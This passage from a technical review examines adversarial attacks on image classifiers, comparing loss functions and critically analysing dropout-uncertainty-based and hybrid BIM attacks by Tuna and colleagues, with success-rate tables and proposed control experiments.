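| YOPO, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
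| Robustness library, ImageNet | 4/255 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

T-MIFPE beat cross-entropy on 29 of 30 models and often came within half a point of AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 iterations. T-MIFPE was never more than 0.19 points better than MIFPE, and it was slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

Yu and colleagues present these gains as evidence that floating-point error is the reason cross-entropy does worse. The evidence is convincing for the model in the opening example, where MIFPE and the margin loss both cut accuracy from 79% to about 40%, but less convincing for ordinary adversarially trained models. The margin loss has no exponentials to saturate, so if rounding were the only problem, it should do about as well as MIFPE. On Rice and colleagues' model, it leaves accuracy a point and a half higher than MIFPE does.

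Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient, which may explain the rest. At logits of 12, 2 and 1, plain cross-entropy gives the second class 73% of the wrong-class weight, and MIFPE gives it 53%. At logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, closer to the boundary, the shares are 82% and 95%. MIFPE therefore spreads the weight across the wrong classes when the lead is large and concentrates it on the second class when the lead is small, much like the alternating attack. An experiment in 64-bit arithmetic on these models could help distinguish the two explanations, since it would reduce the rounding error without changing the weights.

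### When the choice matters

The choice of loss matters most on models with very large logits, or with other defects that mask the gradient of one loss but not another. On these models, it can determine whether a defence appears to work. On most adversarially trained models with an L∞ budget, the accuracy measured with the common losses differs by about one to three points, and occasionally by six. That is too little to make a broken defence look sound, but it is often more than the gap between neighbouring leaderboard entries.

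Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses under an L2 budget. For example, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 reduced the accuracy of the L2 model from Rice and colleagues to 68.58% with cross-entropy, 68.72% with the margin loss and 69.02% with DLR.

Cross-entropy worked better than DLR against models that make random choices, where it helps to keep lowering the confidence in the true class. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on such models, cross-entropy left accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 points lower than DLR did.

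An untargeted attack can overestimate robustness whichever loss it uses. On the MMA model in the last table, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39.76%, but all five losses left it at 47% or more, so even a tester who tried them all might have trusted a figure that was too high. On another model trained by the same method, Croce and Hein's untargeted DLR attack left 50.26% accuracy and the nine-target version left 41.74%. This suggests that the untargeted attacks missed adversarial examples in classes they never steered the image towards.

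## Maximising the model's uncertainty instead of its loss

Every loss in the previous section measures how far the true class leads or trails the others. Tuna and colleagues keep the BIM loop but maximise the dropout variance U instead, which measures how much the network's outputs vary between passes with random units switched off. They look for a nearby image on which the model's answer depends on which units are active.

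The one-step version is FGSM with a different gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ U(x))

The iterative version changes BIM in the same way:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ U(xₙ)) )

### The algorithm step by step

Tuna and colleagues give pseudocode in their 2021 preprint. With BIM-A's stopping rule, the attack runs as follows:

1. Classify the original image with dropout off and store the predicted class.
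2. Run the current image through the network T times with dropout on.
3. Compute the dropout variance U from the class probabilities in these passes.
4. Backpropagate from U to the pixels.
5. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry, and clip it to its allowed range.
6. Classify the new image with dropout off. Stop if the class differs from the stored one. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of iterations.

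The gradient in step 4 is

∇ₓU = (2/CT) Σ_c Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c)) ∇ₓpₜ(c)

The mean p̄(c) also changes with the image, but its contribution cancels because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.

Suppose there are two classes, and the true class gets probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 in two passes. Brightening a certain pixel lowers the first probability at a rate of 0.1 and the second at a rate of 0.3. The gradient of U for that pixel is 0.05 × (−0.1) + (−0.05) × (−0.3) = 0.01, so the attack brightens it, which widens the gap between the passes. If the two rates were swapped, the gradient would be −0.01 and the attack would darken the pixel. A loss-based attack would normally brighten the pixel in either case, because brightening it lowers the true class's probability in both passes.

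The unswapped case is more typical. For a given change in the logits, a two-class probability p changes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.048 for the first pass and 0.128 for the second. The probability from the less confident pass therefore tends to change more, and the two kinds of attack tend to produce the same sign.

The attack only works on networks with dropout layers. Without them, all T passes are identical, U and its gradient are zero, and the image never changes. The pseudocode switches the whole network to training mode for the dropout passes. If the model also has batch normalisation, which behaves differently in training mode, a tester should switch only the dropout layers to that mode.

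Very confident predictions are a bigger problem for the uncertainty-based attack than for the cross-entropy one. When the wrong class's probability is tiny, its deviation from the mean and its slope are both roughly proportional to its size, so the gradient of U is proportional to its square. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient therefore rounds to zero when the top logit leads by about 50, compared with about 100 for cross-entropy. With the logits of 120, 20 and 10 from the earlier example, the uncertainty-based attack would not start.

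### Cost and labels

A direct implementation with Tuna and colleagues' setting of T = 50 needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes per step, while loss-based BIM needs one of each. Their ten steps for MNIST therefore need 500 of each, plus one forward pass per step to check the prediction. A tester could run loss-based BIM from 50 random starting points with about the same computation.

A careful implementation can avoid much of this computation. The layers before the first dropout layer compute the same values in every pass, so they need only one forward and one backward pass. In Tuna and colleagues' digit classifier, those layers include three of the four convolutions. The saving would be greater in a network that uses dropout only in its last few layers. Running the 50 passes in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the computation. In the preprint, Tuna and colleagues tested only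 about 54% of the CIFAR-10 test images because their lab's equipment was limited.

The random passes also add noise because each step draws new sets of active units. The sign of a pixel's gradient can change from one draw to the next if the gradient is weak, so two runs from the same image can produce different perturbed images.

The gradient of U does not depend on a label, and the attack uses the stored prediction only to decide when to stop, so it can run on unlabelled images. This is a small advantage, because loss-based BIM can also run on them by using the predicted class as the label. This advantage made no difference in Tuna and colleagues' tests, which used only correctly classified images.

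Maximising the loss for class y keeps pushing the image away from y wherever the image is. U does not use the label and depends only on how much the passes disagree, so it does not distinguish the original class from the wrong ones.

### Whether uncertainty marks unfamiliar images

Tuna and colleagues argue that a model is most uncertain, and makes most of its errors, where it had little training data. They illustrate this with a small network of ten hidden neurons, trained to reproduce the line y = −x + 1 from points on a limited interval. Outside that interval, both the dropout variance and the error were high. Changing an image to increase the model's uncertainty should therefore move it into a region where the model fails.

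This example is a regression, where the output and its spread between passes can grow without limit, whereas a classifier's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If, far from the training data, a class's logit leads by 10 in one pass and by 20 in another, the logits differ a lot, but both probabilities are almost exactly 1 and their variance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Smith and Gal found such regions in a dropout classifier for MNIST. They mapped the classifier's uncertainty over a plane using an autoencoder, a network that compresses each digit to two numbers and can decode any two numbers into an image. The map was reasonable near the real digits, but further out it had "holes" where the decoded images were nonsense and the classifier was still confident. For example, it confidently classified a meaningless shape as a 2. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the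 holes.

Another of their experiments supports the link between mutual information and unfamiliar images. When they blended pairs of digits in the autoencoder's compressed space, the blends still looked like digits, if ambiguous ones, and mutual information stayed roughly constant from one digit to the other. Blending the digits pixel by pixel produced images that looked like nothing in the training set, and mutual information peaked clearly between the two digits.

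Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a variance measure on groups of five networks instead of dropout passes. It distinguished Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) from MNIST digits with an AUC of 0.88, and CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUC of 0.76. Dropout may do worse. According to Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, both dropout and groups of networks underperform at estimating epistemic uncertainty.

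High variance is thus a fair sign that an image is unfamiliar, though an unfamiliar image can also have low variance. But these tests compare whole datasets or very different images. An attack with a small budget stays close to the familiar image it starts from, so variance can rise simply because the image is approaching a decision boundary, where the passes start to give different classes. A successful attack therefore hasn't necessarily found a region with little training data.

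Tuna and colleagues also argue that a trained model only approximates the best possible predictor, so an attack that relies on its loss inherits the approximation's errors, which uncertainty can help correct. This reasoning is weak because the attacker wants to fool the trained model, not the ideal one, and the trained model's own loss measures its mistakes exactly. The dropout variance also comes from the same trained weights. Uncertainty could still help if its gradient led the attack around a poor local maximum of the loss, but it would then be improving the search rather than compensating for missing data.

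### Why rising uncertainty leads to the boundary

With two classes, let m be the mean probability of the true class over the passes. Each probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is at most p, and the mean of p² is at most m. The variance is the mean of p² minus m², and therefore

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

The limit is 0.0099 at m = 0.99, 0.09 at m = 0.9 and 0.25 at m = 0.5, where the averaged prediction changes class. To push the variance above 0.09, an attack must bring the mean probability below 0.9. Smith and Gal make the same point about mutual information, which cannot exceed predictive entropy and so is low wherever the model's averaged prediction is confident.

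The variance reaches the limit only if every pass gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Sale and colleagues show what makes up the rest, using the law of total variance:

m(1 − m) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p

They treat the first term on the right as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. If four passes give 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 0.25, the first term is 0.225, and the second term, the variance, is 0.025, a tenth of its limit.

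The limit is also the same on both sides of the boundary. It is 0.24 both at m = 0.6, where the averaged prediction is right, and at m = 0.4, where it is wrong. So raising the uncertainty pushes the image towards the boundary but does not generally push it across.

With more classes, the limit on U becomes (1 − Σ m_c²)/C, which is highest when all classes have the same mean probability. For ten classes that maximum is 0.09, compared with 0.05 when two classes tie and the other eight are at zero. Swapping the probabilities of any two classes leaves the limit unchanged, so it still does not favour a wrong class over the true one.

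The point where the variance peaks depends on how much dropout changes the logits at each point. As in the earlier example of BIM-A and BIM-B, let d be the wrong class's logit minus the true class's. Suppose there are two dropout passes, one that raises d and one that lowers it by the same amount. The table gives the dropout variance for three sizes of shift: 1 everywhere, 1 + 0.4d, which grows towards the wrong class, and 1 − 0.4d, which shrinks towards it.

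| d | Constant shift | Growing shift | Shrinking shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (correct) | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.046 |
| −1 (correct) | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| 0 (boundary) | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1 (wrong) | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.0004 |

The variance peaks at the boundary if the shift is constant, at about d = 0.76 if the shift grows, and at about d = −0.76 if the shift shrinks. Tuna and colleagues are therefore right that the peak can lie beyond the boundary, but it can also lie before the boundary.

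Suppose an attack starts at d = −2 and each step changes d by 0.6. With a constant shift, it goes through −1.4, −0.8 and −0.2 to 0.4, where the model misclassifies the image and BIM-A stops. It crosses the boundary only because the last step overshoots the variance's peak. With a growing shift, it takes the same path, but because the variance is higher on the other side. With a shrinking shift, it reaches −0.2, where the variance rises in the other direction, so the next step returns it to −0.8. It then alternates between these two points, and the model never misclassifies the image. Loss-based BIM would succeed in all three cases, because its loss always rises with d.

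As long as the shift is constant and the image is on the correct side of the boundary, the variance also rises with d, so its gradient has the same sign as the loss gradient for every pixel. The two attacks are therefore identical until the image reaches the boundary. They differ only insofar as the effect of dropout varies from place to place or other classes matter.

### Lowering the uncertainty after the label changes

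An image at the boundary is one on which the passes disagree, so a detector based on dropout variance can easily flag it. The uncertainty-based BIM-B tries to avoid this by reversing direction. It raises U until the predicted class changes, then subtracts the signed step instead of adding it:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ U(xₙ)) )

It keeps lowering U for its remaining iterations to produce an image that the model misclassifies with little disagreement between passes.

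Whether this works depends on which side of the peak the image is on when the label changes. In the growing case, an attack with steps of 0.6 crosses the boundary and reaches d = 0.4, short of the peak at 0.76. The variance falls towards the original class, so BIM-B moves back to −0.2, −0.8 and −1.4, and the image ends up correctly classified. With steps of 0.95, the attack would cross from −0.1 to 0.85, just past the peak. Lowering the variance would then move the image further into the wrong class. Tuna and colleagues describe the two outcomes as landing on the near or far side of an "uncertainty hill" after crossing the boundary.

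Such a slide is permanent in the pseudocode because a flag makes the attack lower U once the label has changed, and nothing resets the flag if the image returns to its original class. A tester could avoid losing a successful result by saving the first misclassified image. Without this safeguard, BIM-B's success rate cannot exceed BIM-A's, because the two attacks follow the same path until the label changes, apart from the randomness of dropout.

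A peak beyond the boundary therefore helps BIM-A by drawing the image across, but makes BIM-B more likely to fail. Loss-based BIM-B does not have this conflict because it keeps raising the loss after the label changes. Feinman and colleagues found that this alone left most CIFAR-10 images with lower dropout variance than their originals.

Tuna and colleagues explain the low success of their BIM-B by arguing that uncertainty, unlike the loss, need not peak at the decision boundary. They are wrong to contrast the two, since cross-entropy doesn't peak there either. But their results give some support to the claim about uncertainty. BIM-B's success rate was 4 to 13 percentage points below BIM-A's, and on the images that account for this gap, lowering the uncertainty must have led back to the original class.

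Part of the gap could also arise because the attack checks the label with dropout off, while the variance depends on the passes with dropout on. If the dropout-off prediction changes class slightly earlier than the average of the passes, an image can be misclassified before it reaches a variance peak that lies exactly on the averaged prediction's boundary.

Tuna and colleagues trace only one run in detail, and it does not show uncertainty peaking after the label changed. In that run, the model came to classify a handwritten 6 as a 4. BIM-B then lowered the uncertainty, and the label stayed wrong. They take this to mean that the image had already passed the peak. The label changed at the fourth iteration in the preprint, and at the 11th and 13th in the journal version for the attacks it compares. The main MNIST tests ran for only ten iterations, so the journal's trace must come from a run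 with different settings.

Smith and Gal provide indirect evidence of what happens past the boundary. They attacked a classifier of cats and dogs with loss-based BIM and kept only the successful attacks. An adversarial image had higher predictive entropy than a clean or noisy one in only 6% of random pairs, but higher mutual information in 73%. The model's averaged predictions were usually more confident on adversarial images, which lowers the maximum possible epistemic uncertainty, but its passes still usually disagreed more. This shows that disagreement can stay above its normal level once an image is well into the wrong class, though the comparison cannot locate the peak because it doesn't include images at the boundary.

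Tuna and colleagues also saw a possible defence in the slide back to the original class, and they end the journal article by suggesting that lowering an adversarial image's uncertainty might restore it. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022), reports an "uncertainty-based reversal" for attacks that leave images near the boundary, with a worst-case success rate of around 95%. If the method works by lowering the same dropout variance, this result supports the view that the variance peaks beyond the boundary. If it peaked exactly on the boundary, lowering it would tend to move an image that had just crossed further into the wrong class.

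### Two loss surfaces

To show that the uncertainty gradient can be useful, Tuna and colleagues plotted the loss around two MNIST digits. They made three plots for each digit, varying the image along a different pair of directions in each: the loss gradient and a random direction, the uncertainty gradient and the same random direction, and the two gradients. The table gives the highest loss in each plot and the number of pixels where the two gradients had the same sign.

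| Digit | Loss direction | Uncertainty direction | Both | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit (a 7) | 3.783 | 3.713 | 4.167 | 693 of 784 |
| Second digit | 0.285 | 0.811 | 0.845 | 639 of 784 |

The losses are easier to compare as probabilities of the true class. For the 7, the lowest probabilities are 2.3%, 2.4% and 1.6%. The model classifies the digit as a 2 in all three plots, so the choice of direction makes little difference. For the second digit, the lowest probabilities are 75%, 44% and 43%. The true class always has more than half the probability in the loss direction, so the model never misclassifies the digit there, but it does in the uncertainty direction.

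The signs of the two gradients agree on 88% of pixels for the 7 and 82% for the second digit, far more than the 50% expected of unrelated directions. This fits the argument that the gradients mostly point the same way while an image is on the correct side of the boundary. For the second digit, the disagreement on the other 145 pixels was still enough to determine whether the attack succeeded.

The second digit proves that the loss gradient at the original image is not always the best direction for a large step, as FGSM's weakness on curved surfaces had already shown. Loss-based BIM can change direction after every step, so this example doesn't prove that it would fail on the digit. Running both iterative attacks on the digit would test this directly.

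The higher loss in the combined plots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a plot of two useful directions has an advantage over a plot of one useful and one random direction. Where the two signs agree, a full step of ε along each would move a pixel by 2ε, so the comparison is fair only if the combined change also stays within the budget.

Two chosen images cannot show how often the uncertainty direction is better, or whether its advantage comes from uncertainty at all. When following the loss gradient fails, changing the sign of 145 random pixels might also help. Repeating the plots over the whole test set, with such random changes as a control, would answer both questions. The loss-based and uncertainty-based versions of FGSM, a one-step attack, had almost the same success rate over the full MNIST test set, which already provides part of the answer.

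Following the variance's own gradient may not be the most effective way to change it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) attacks a model's confidence estimates without changing its predictions. When the estimate was dropout variance over ten passes, attacking the ordinary softmax score disrupted it more than attacking the variance directly.

### Earlier universal perturbations

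Liu, Ji and colleagues based an attack on an uncertainty estimate before Tuna and colleagues did. Their 2019 paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, uses the estimate to make a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The method needs the network but none of its training images.

The method feeds the pattern itself into the network and measures how strongly each neuron in the convolutional layers responds. It adds up the logarithms of these responses, averages the total over ten passes with dropout, and adjusts the pattern to raise this average. Liu and colleagues reason that a pattern which activates more neurons makes the output less reliable, and they call the quantity "virtual" epistemic uncertainty. It has little in common with dropout variance, because it increases with the strength of the responses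 and contains no term for disagreement between passes.

Liu and colleagues also start from an image of a repeated texture, such as rows of circles, and keep the pattern close to that style. They do this because networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. The table shows fooling rates with a budget of 10 out of 255. The fooling rate is the share of ImageNet validation images whose predicted class changes. GD-UAP is an earlier method that also raises activations without using images.

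| Network | GD-UAP | Uncertainty objective | GD-UAP with texture | Uncertainty objective with texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 85.96% | 87.75% | 86.53% | 90.10% |
| GoogLeNet | 51.61% | 61.41% | 58.37% | 67.12% |
| VGG-16 | 45.47% | 48.46% | 51.63% | 53.09% |
| VGG-19 | 40.68% | 41.66% | 46.83% | 48.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.59% | 38.87% | 63.71% | 65.84% |
| ResNet-150 | 28.87% | 32.87% | 50.35% | 53.51% |

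Replacing GD-UAP's objective with the uncertainty objective raised the fooling rate on every network, by 3.8 points on average. (Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.68%, which does not match these figures.) Most of the combined gain comes from the texture, which raised GD-UAP's fooling rate by 11.5 points on average and by 28 points on ResNet-50.

Even the smaller gain may have little to do with dropout, since Liu and colleagues report that versions with ordinary dropout or none performed comparably. The remaining difference is in the formula. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes GD-UAP as taking the logarithm of each whole layer's response, which a few very active neurons can dominate. Liu and colleagues' method takes the logarithm for each neuron separately, which rewards activating many weak neurons.

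Chaubey and colleagues compare published fooling rates on VGG-19. The uncertainty-based method reached 48.9%. Another method that also needs no training images reached 72.8%; it first reconstructs typical examples of each class from the network. Methods that use real images reached up to 84.6%.

Tuna and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues' method as computationally intensive because it adds up a value for every neuron, and present the variance of the final probabilities as a more efficient alternative. But Liu and colleagues' method computes a single universal perturbation for all images, with ten passes per step, while Tuna and colleagues' attack uses fifty passes per step and starts again for each image.

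## Combining loss and uncertainty, and the direct comparison of the variants

The hybrid attack takes a loss step and an uncertainty step in the same iteration. Tuna and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with dropout off and the gradient of the dropout variance U with dropout on, then add a signed step for each before clipping:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ U(xₙ)) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₙ, y)) )

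The hybrid attack stops at the first misclassification, as BIM-A does. It had the highest success rate on all three datasets the researchers tested, and they conclude that loss and uncertainty make up for each other's weaknesses. But the hybrid also takes larger steps than the attacks it beat and needs far more computation than the loss-based one, so either difference could explain its higher success rate.

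### What adding the two signs does

A pixel moves by 2α if its loss and uncertainty gradients have the same sign, and stays still if the signs differ, because the two steps cancel. The hybrid is therefore loss-based BIM with a doubled step, applied only to pixels where the signs agree, so it never moves a pixel against the loss gradient.

This role is smaller than the plots of the loss around two digits suggest. For one of those digits, the model made a mistake in the uncertainty direction but not in the loss direction, and the two directions differed on 145 pixels. The hybrid's first step leaves those pixels unchanged instead of following the uncertainty gradient, and moves the other 639 by 2α.

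The size of the gradient entries does not affect how far a pixel moves. If a pixel's entry is 0.5 in the loss gradient and −0.0001 in the uncertainty gradient, the pixel does not move, although a new draw of dropout units could easily reverse the sign of such a small entry. A pixel whose uncertainty sign is random moves by 2α in half of the iterations and not at all in the rest, so its average movement is α, the same as in BIM. At the agreement rates that Tuna and colleagues counted for the two digits, 88% and 82%, the average movement per pixel is about 1.8α and 1.6α.

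The two-pixel example from earlier shows how a doubled step alone can produce a faster attack. It has two classes, a budget of 10 and α = 2, and BIM succeeds at step five. If dropout shifts the logits by the same amount everywhere, the uncertainty gradient has the same signs as the loss gradient up to the boundary, so it contributes no information. The hybrid then moves in steps of 4:

| Step | BIM: (a, b) | BIM: lead | Hybrid: (a, b) | Hybrid: lead |
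|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 1.7 | (4, 4) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 1.0 | (8, 4) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (6, 4) | 0.6 | (10, 4) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (8, 4) | 0.2 | stopped | |
| 5 | (10, 4) | −0.2 | | |

Both attacks end at the same image. With a limit of four iterations, however, the hybrid would score a success and BIM a failure.

Cancellation can also stop the hybrid completely. In the earlier case, dropout's effect shrinks towards the wrong class, so the variance peaks at d = −0.76, before the boundary at d = 0. Suppose an ordinary step changes d by 0.6 and the image starts at d = −1.9. The hybrid's first step takes it to −0.7, just past the peak. There, the uncertainty gradient points back towards the peak and the loss gradient points towards the boundary. The two cancel on every pixel, so the image stops changing. Loss-based BIM would pass through −1.3, −0.7 and −0.1 and succeed at 0.5. In a real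 network, new dropout draws and other classes would probably free some of the pixels.

### Models and settings

Tuna and colleagues tested one network per dataset, none of them trained to resist attacks. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers are small networks with four convolutional layers each. The MNIST network has up to 20 filters per layer and was trained for 7 epochs (passes through the training set), while the Fashion-MNIST network has up to 64 and was trained for 10. For CIFAR-10 they took VGG-A, an 11-layer network already trained on ImageNet, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained its dense layers for 10 epochs. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels to fit VGG-A's input size.

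The table below lists the settings. Its last two rows assume that a pixel's gradient signs never change and, for the hybrid, always agree.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.05% | 91.15% | 89.07% |
| Budget ε | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2/255 |
| Step size α | 0.2ε | 0.2ε | 0.3ε |
| Iterations | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| BIM steps to reach the edge | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Hybrid steps to reach the edge | 3 | 3 | 2 |

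The paper gives conflicting dropout rates for the Fashion-MNIST network, 0.5 in the description of its layers and 0.25 in the list of training parameters. Anyone replicating the work would need to know which is correct, because the rate affects both U and its gradient.

### The success rates

The journal version reports these success rates:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
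| FGSM, loss | 46.81% | 59.28% | 72.42% |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.29% | 62.89% | 71.52% |
| BIM-A, loss | 82.56% | 82.96% | 89.44% |
| BIM-A, uncertainty | 76.09% | 84.83% | 86.77% |
| BIM-B, uncertainty | 65.43% | 71.71% | 82.98% |
| BIM-A, hybrid | 85.14% | 90.13% | 91.06% |

Tuna and colleagues describe the loss-based and uncertainty-based attacks as similar in strength. That is a fair description of the one-step versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the iterative uncertainty-based attack was 6.5 points weaker than the loss-based one on MNIST and 2.7 points weaker on CIFAR-10.

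Fashion-MNIST is the exception and provides the table's best evidence for targeting uncertainty. With the same step size, the uncertainty gradient beat the loss gradient by 3.6 points in one step and by 1.9 points over ten. But the uncertainty gradient is computed from 50 thinned versions of the network, while the loss gradient comes from a single pass with dropout off. Averaging the loss gradient over the same 50 versions might have helped just as much, but the paper does not include that comparison.

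The hybrid beat loss-based BIM-A by 2.6 points on MNIST, 7.2 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Loss-based BIM-A had less room for improvement on CIFAR-10, so it also helps to compare the number of failures. The hybrid failed on 15% fewer images on MNIST, 42% fewer on Fashion-MNIST and 15% fewer on CIFAR-10.

### Differences between the preprint and the journal version

The preprint from February 2021 ranks the attacks in the same order, but many of its numbers differ:

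| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, loss | 47.34% | 59.40% | 70.83% |
| FGSM, uncertainty | 47.80% | 62.73% | 69.76% |
| BIM-A, loss | 82.59% | 82.86% | 88.06% |
| BIM-A, uncertainty | 75.68% | 84.71% | 85.57% |
| BIM-B, uncertainty | 65.13% | 71.60% | 81.05% |
| BIM-A, hybrid | 85.40% | 89.92% | 90.03% |

According to the abstract of the journal version, the hybrid raised the success rate on MNIST from 82.59% to 85.14%. The table in the same version gives the starting figure as 82.56%, a difference too small to matter. The abstract's figure matches the preprint's table, so it is probably left over from the preprint.

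The obvious explanation for the changes of one to two points on CIFAR-10 is that the preprint used about 54% of the test images and a network with 88.78% clean accuracy, whereas the journal version's network reached 89.07%.

The change in the MNIST result for loss-based FGSM is harder to explain. This attack has no random element, and both versions report the same clean accuracy, yet its success rate fell by 0.53 points, or about 52 images. Either the weights or the code must have changed. It is therefore reasonable to assume that these figures can shift by at least half a point for reasons unrelated to the choice of attack.

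### Whether chance could explain the lead

The MNIST network classified 9,905 of the 10,000 test images correctly. For a success rate p measured on n images, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 0.38 percentage points for loss-based BIM-A and 0.36 for the hybrid. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.38² + 0.36²), or 0.52 points. The observed difference is 2.58 points, about five times as large.

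By the same calculation, the lead of 7.17 points on Fashion-MNIST has a standard error of 0.50 points. The lead of 1.62 points on CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 0.44 points if the journal version used the whole test set, or about 0.6 if it used only 54% of it. Even with the larger standard error, the CIFAR-10 lead would be more than two and a half times the standard error.

These estimates are probably too cautious, because both attacks ran on the same images. The standard error of such a paired comparison depends on the number of images on which only one attack succeeded. On MNIST, the hybrid fooled the network on about 255 more images than loss-based BIM-A did. If the hybrid succeeded wherever BIM-A did, the standard error would be only 0.16 points. Readers could calculate the exact value if the result for each image were published.

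Sampling error alone therefore doesn't explain the hybrid's lead. But the calculation accounts only for the choice of test images. With only one network per dataset, it can't show whether the lead would hold for another network trained on the same data. It also doesn't test whether uncertainty caused the lead.

### The doubled step and the missing control runs

Tuna and colleagues also compare how many iterations the attacks need to fool the MNIST network on the handwritten 6 from the previous section. The loss-based attack needed 4 iterations and the hybrid 2 in the preprint, but 11 and 6 in the journal version. They take the hybrid's speed as proof that it is more effective.

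On a straight path, doubling the step size would give exactly these numbers. An image that first becomes misclassified between three and four steps of α takes two steps of 2α, and one that first becomes misclassified between ten and eleven takes six. Real paths are not straight and some pixels stay still, so the exact match may be partly luck. But since a larger step could explain the numbers, the example is no evidence that using uncertainty helps.

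It is less clear whether larger steps also explain the success rates. Loss-based BIM could already reach the edge of the budget on all three datasets, so the hybrid's advantage did not come only from being able to change pixels by more. But its doubled step leaves more iterations for corrections after reaching the edge, seven instead of five on MNIST and three instead of one on CIFAR-10. Large steps can also help in themselves. Croce and Hein found that they made the attack stronger on some defended models, but weaker on others.

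The hybrid gained most on Fashion-MNIST, which is also the only dataset on which uncertainty-based BIM-A beat loss-based BIM-A. If spare iterations were the main cause of its gains, it should have gained most on CIFAR-10, where loss-based BIM had only one to spare. This pattern suggests that the uncertainty gradient contributed something on Fashion-MNIST, but only weakly, because there are just three datasets and they also differ in network, budget and number of iterations.

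The hybrid also uses more computation, which confounds the comparison. Each of its iterations needs the 50 dropout passes plus one pass for the loss, so loss-based BIM could run from 51 random starts with the same computation. On the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, twenty starts lowered robust accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points, about the same as the hybrid's lead on MNIST. The models and budgets are different, so restarts might lower accuracy by more or less here.

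The paper reports no loss-only run with doubled steps, with restarts or with equal computation. The most important missing run is also the cheapest: loss-based BIM-A with a step of 2α and everything else unchanged. It needs one line of code and about a fiftieth of the hybrid's computation. Other runs would separate the remaining explanations:

| Control run | What it would mean if it matched the hybrid |
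|---|---|
| Loss only, step 2α | The larger step is enough |
| Loss only, step 2α, with as many pixels held still as in the hybrid, but chosen at random | Skipping some pixels helps, whichever they are |
| Loss gradient averaged over 50 dropout passes, step 2α | Averaging over thinned networks helps, not the variance |
| Loss only, from 51 random starts | The extra computation is enough |
| Loss-based and uncertainty-based BIM-A run separately, counting a success by either | Both gradients are useful, but adding them in one step is not |

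The last of these runs takes about as much computation as the hybrid, and Tuna and colleagues had already run both of the attacks it combines. They report each attack's success rate, but not the number of images on which at least one succeeded. To match the hybrid on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, the uncertainty-based attack would have to succeed on 15% of the images where the loss-based one failed. On Fashion-MNIST, where the uncertainty-based attack was the stronger of the two, the loss-based attack would have to succeed on 35% of the images where the uncertainty-based one failed. All three rates seem achievable.

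Another clean test would be a one-step hybrid that moves each pixel by ε along the sign of the loss gradient and by ε along the sign of the uncertainty gradient, then clips the total change to ε. A pixel changes by ε where the signs agree and stays the same where they differ. Because clipping rules out changes of 2ε, any gain over FGSM would have to come from leaving some pixels unchanged. If the loss were linear, doing so could only reduce the gain in loss, so the test would also show how much curvature matters.

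### The CIFAR-10 budget

The budget of 0.2/255 is a fifth of one grey level and 40 times smaller than the usual 8/255, yet one FGSM step fooled the network on 72% of images. In *TENET* (2023), a later defence paper from the same group, FGSM with a budget twenty times as large fooled a smaller CIFAR-10 network on only 63% of images.

Part of the explanation may be the enlargement to 224 by 224, which raises the number of input values from 3,072 to 150,528. Ordinary interpolation computes each new value as a weighted average of old ones, so a change of at most ε to the small image becomes a change of at most ε to the large one. Most changes to the large image, however, cannot be produced by changing the small one. An attack on the enlarged image can therefore make every change available to an attack on the original, and many others. This fits the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that many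 tiny changes add up when there are more inputs.

Neither version of the paper states whether the attack changes the small picture or the enlarged one, or whether ε applies before or after normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If ε applies afterwards, the change in the actual picture is smaller still, at about a twentieth of a grey level. Tuna and colleagues have released their code, so it is worth checking the units there before reusing the CIFAR-10 figures.

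The value is unlikely to be a misprint, because both versions give it and the group evidently uses this notation for very small changes. *TENET*, for example, uses 0.2/255 as the budget of its defence on CIFAR-10, alongside attack budgets of 4/255.

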